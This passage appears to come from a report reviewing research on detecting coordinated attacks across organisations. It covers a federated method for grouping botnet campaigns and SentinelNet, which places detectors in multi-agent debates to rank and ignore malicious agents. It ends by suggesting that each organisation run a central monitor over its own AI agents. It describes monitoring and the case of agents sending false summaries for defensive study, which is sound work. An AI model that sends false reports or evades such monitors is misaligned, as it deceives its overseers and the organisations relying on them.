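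The researchers scored the groups on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true campaigns and about 0 means agreement no better than chance. On data from 13 botnets (networks of hijacked computers), their method averaged 0.85 over the first seven rounds of training and reached 0.97 in its best round. On a more varied set of attacks, it averaged 0.43 and reached 0.58, with large differences between runs. The best-round figures are optimistic because an operator who didn't already know the true campaigns couldn't tell which round was best.

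Their method also had each organisation train on known signs of an attack, such as suspicious addresses. Ordinary training without these signs scored about as well, so they added no clear benefit. Most of the signal seems to have come from differences in the organisations' traffic. That signal was also fragile. When each organisation made ten passes over its local data per round instead of one, the best score on the botnets fell from 0.97 to below 0.40.

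Röder and colleagues show that a server can find a shared pattern without raw logs, but their design still needs the server. The server has to examine each organisation's changes separately, which rules out the usual cryptographic method of hiding them in a combined total. Someone who obtained the changes might be able to reconstruct some of the private data behind them. The design also relies on every organisation being honest, and it identifies which organisations face the same attacker but doesn't stop an attack in progress.

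*SentinelNet* (2025) comes closer to doing without a centre. It places detectors inside selected agents in a debate, and each detector scores the other agents' messages, ranks the agents over several rounds and ignores the lowest-ranked ones. The rest of the group can still use their messages. But every detector can read all the responses in the shared debate, whereas the hospital would have only its own logs and whatever its partners chose to send. Always ignoring the lowest-ranked agents may also mean discarding messages from honest ones when nobody is attacking.

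Neither test covered a case where hosts held different fragments of the evidence and exchanged summaries directly, with some hosts sending false ones. The three organisations could still make modest use of the idea. Each could run a central monitor for its own agents, exchange lists of transfers between organisations with the other two, and keep full logs in case the lists revealed something suspicious that called for a joint investigation.
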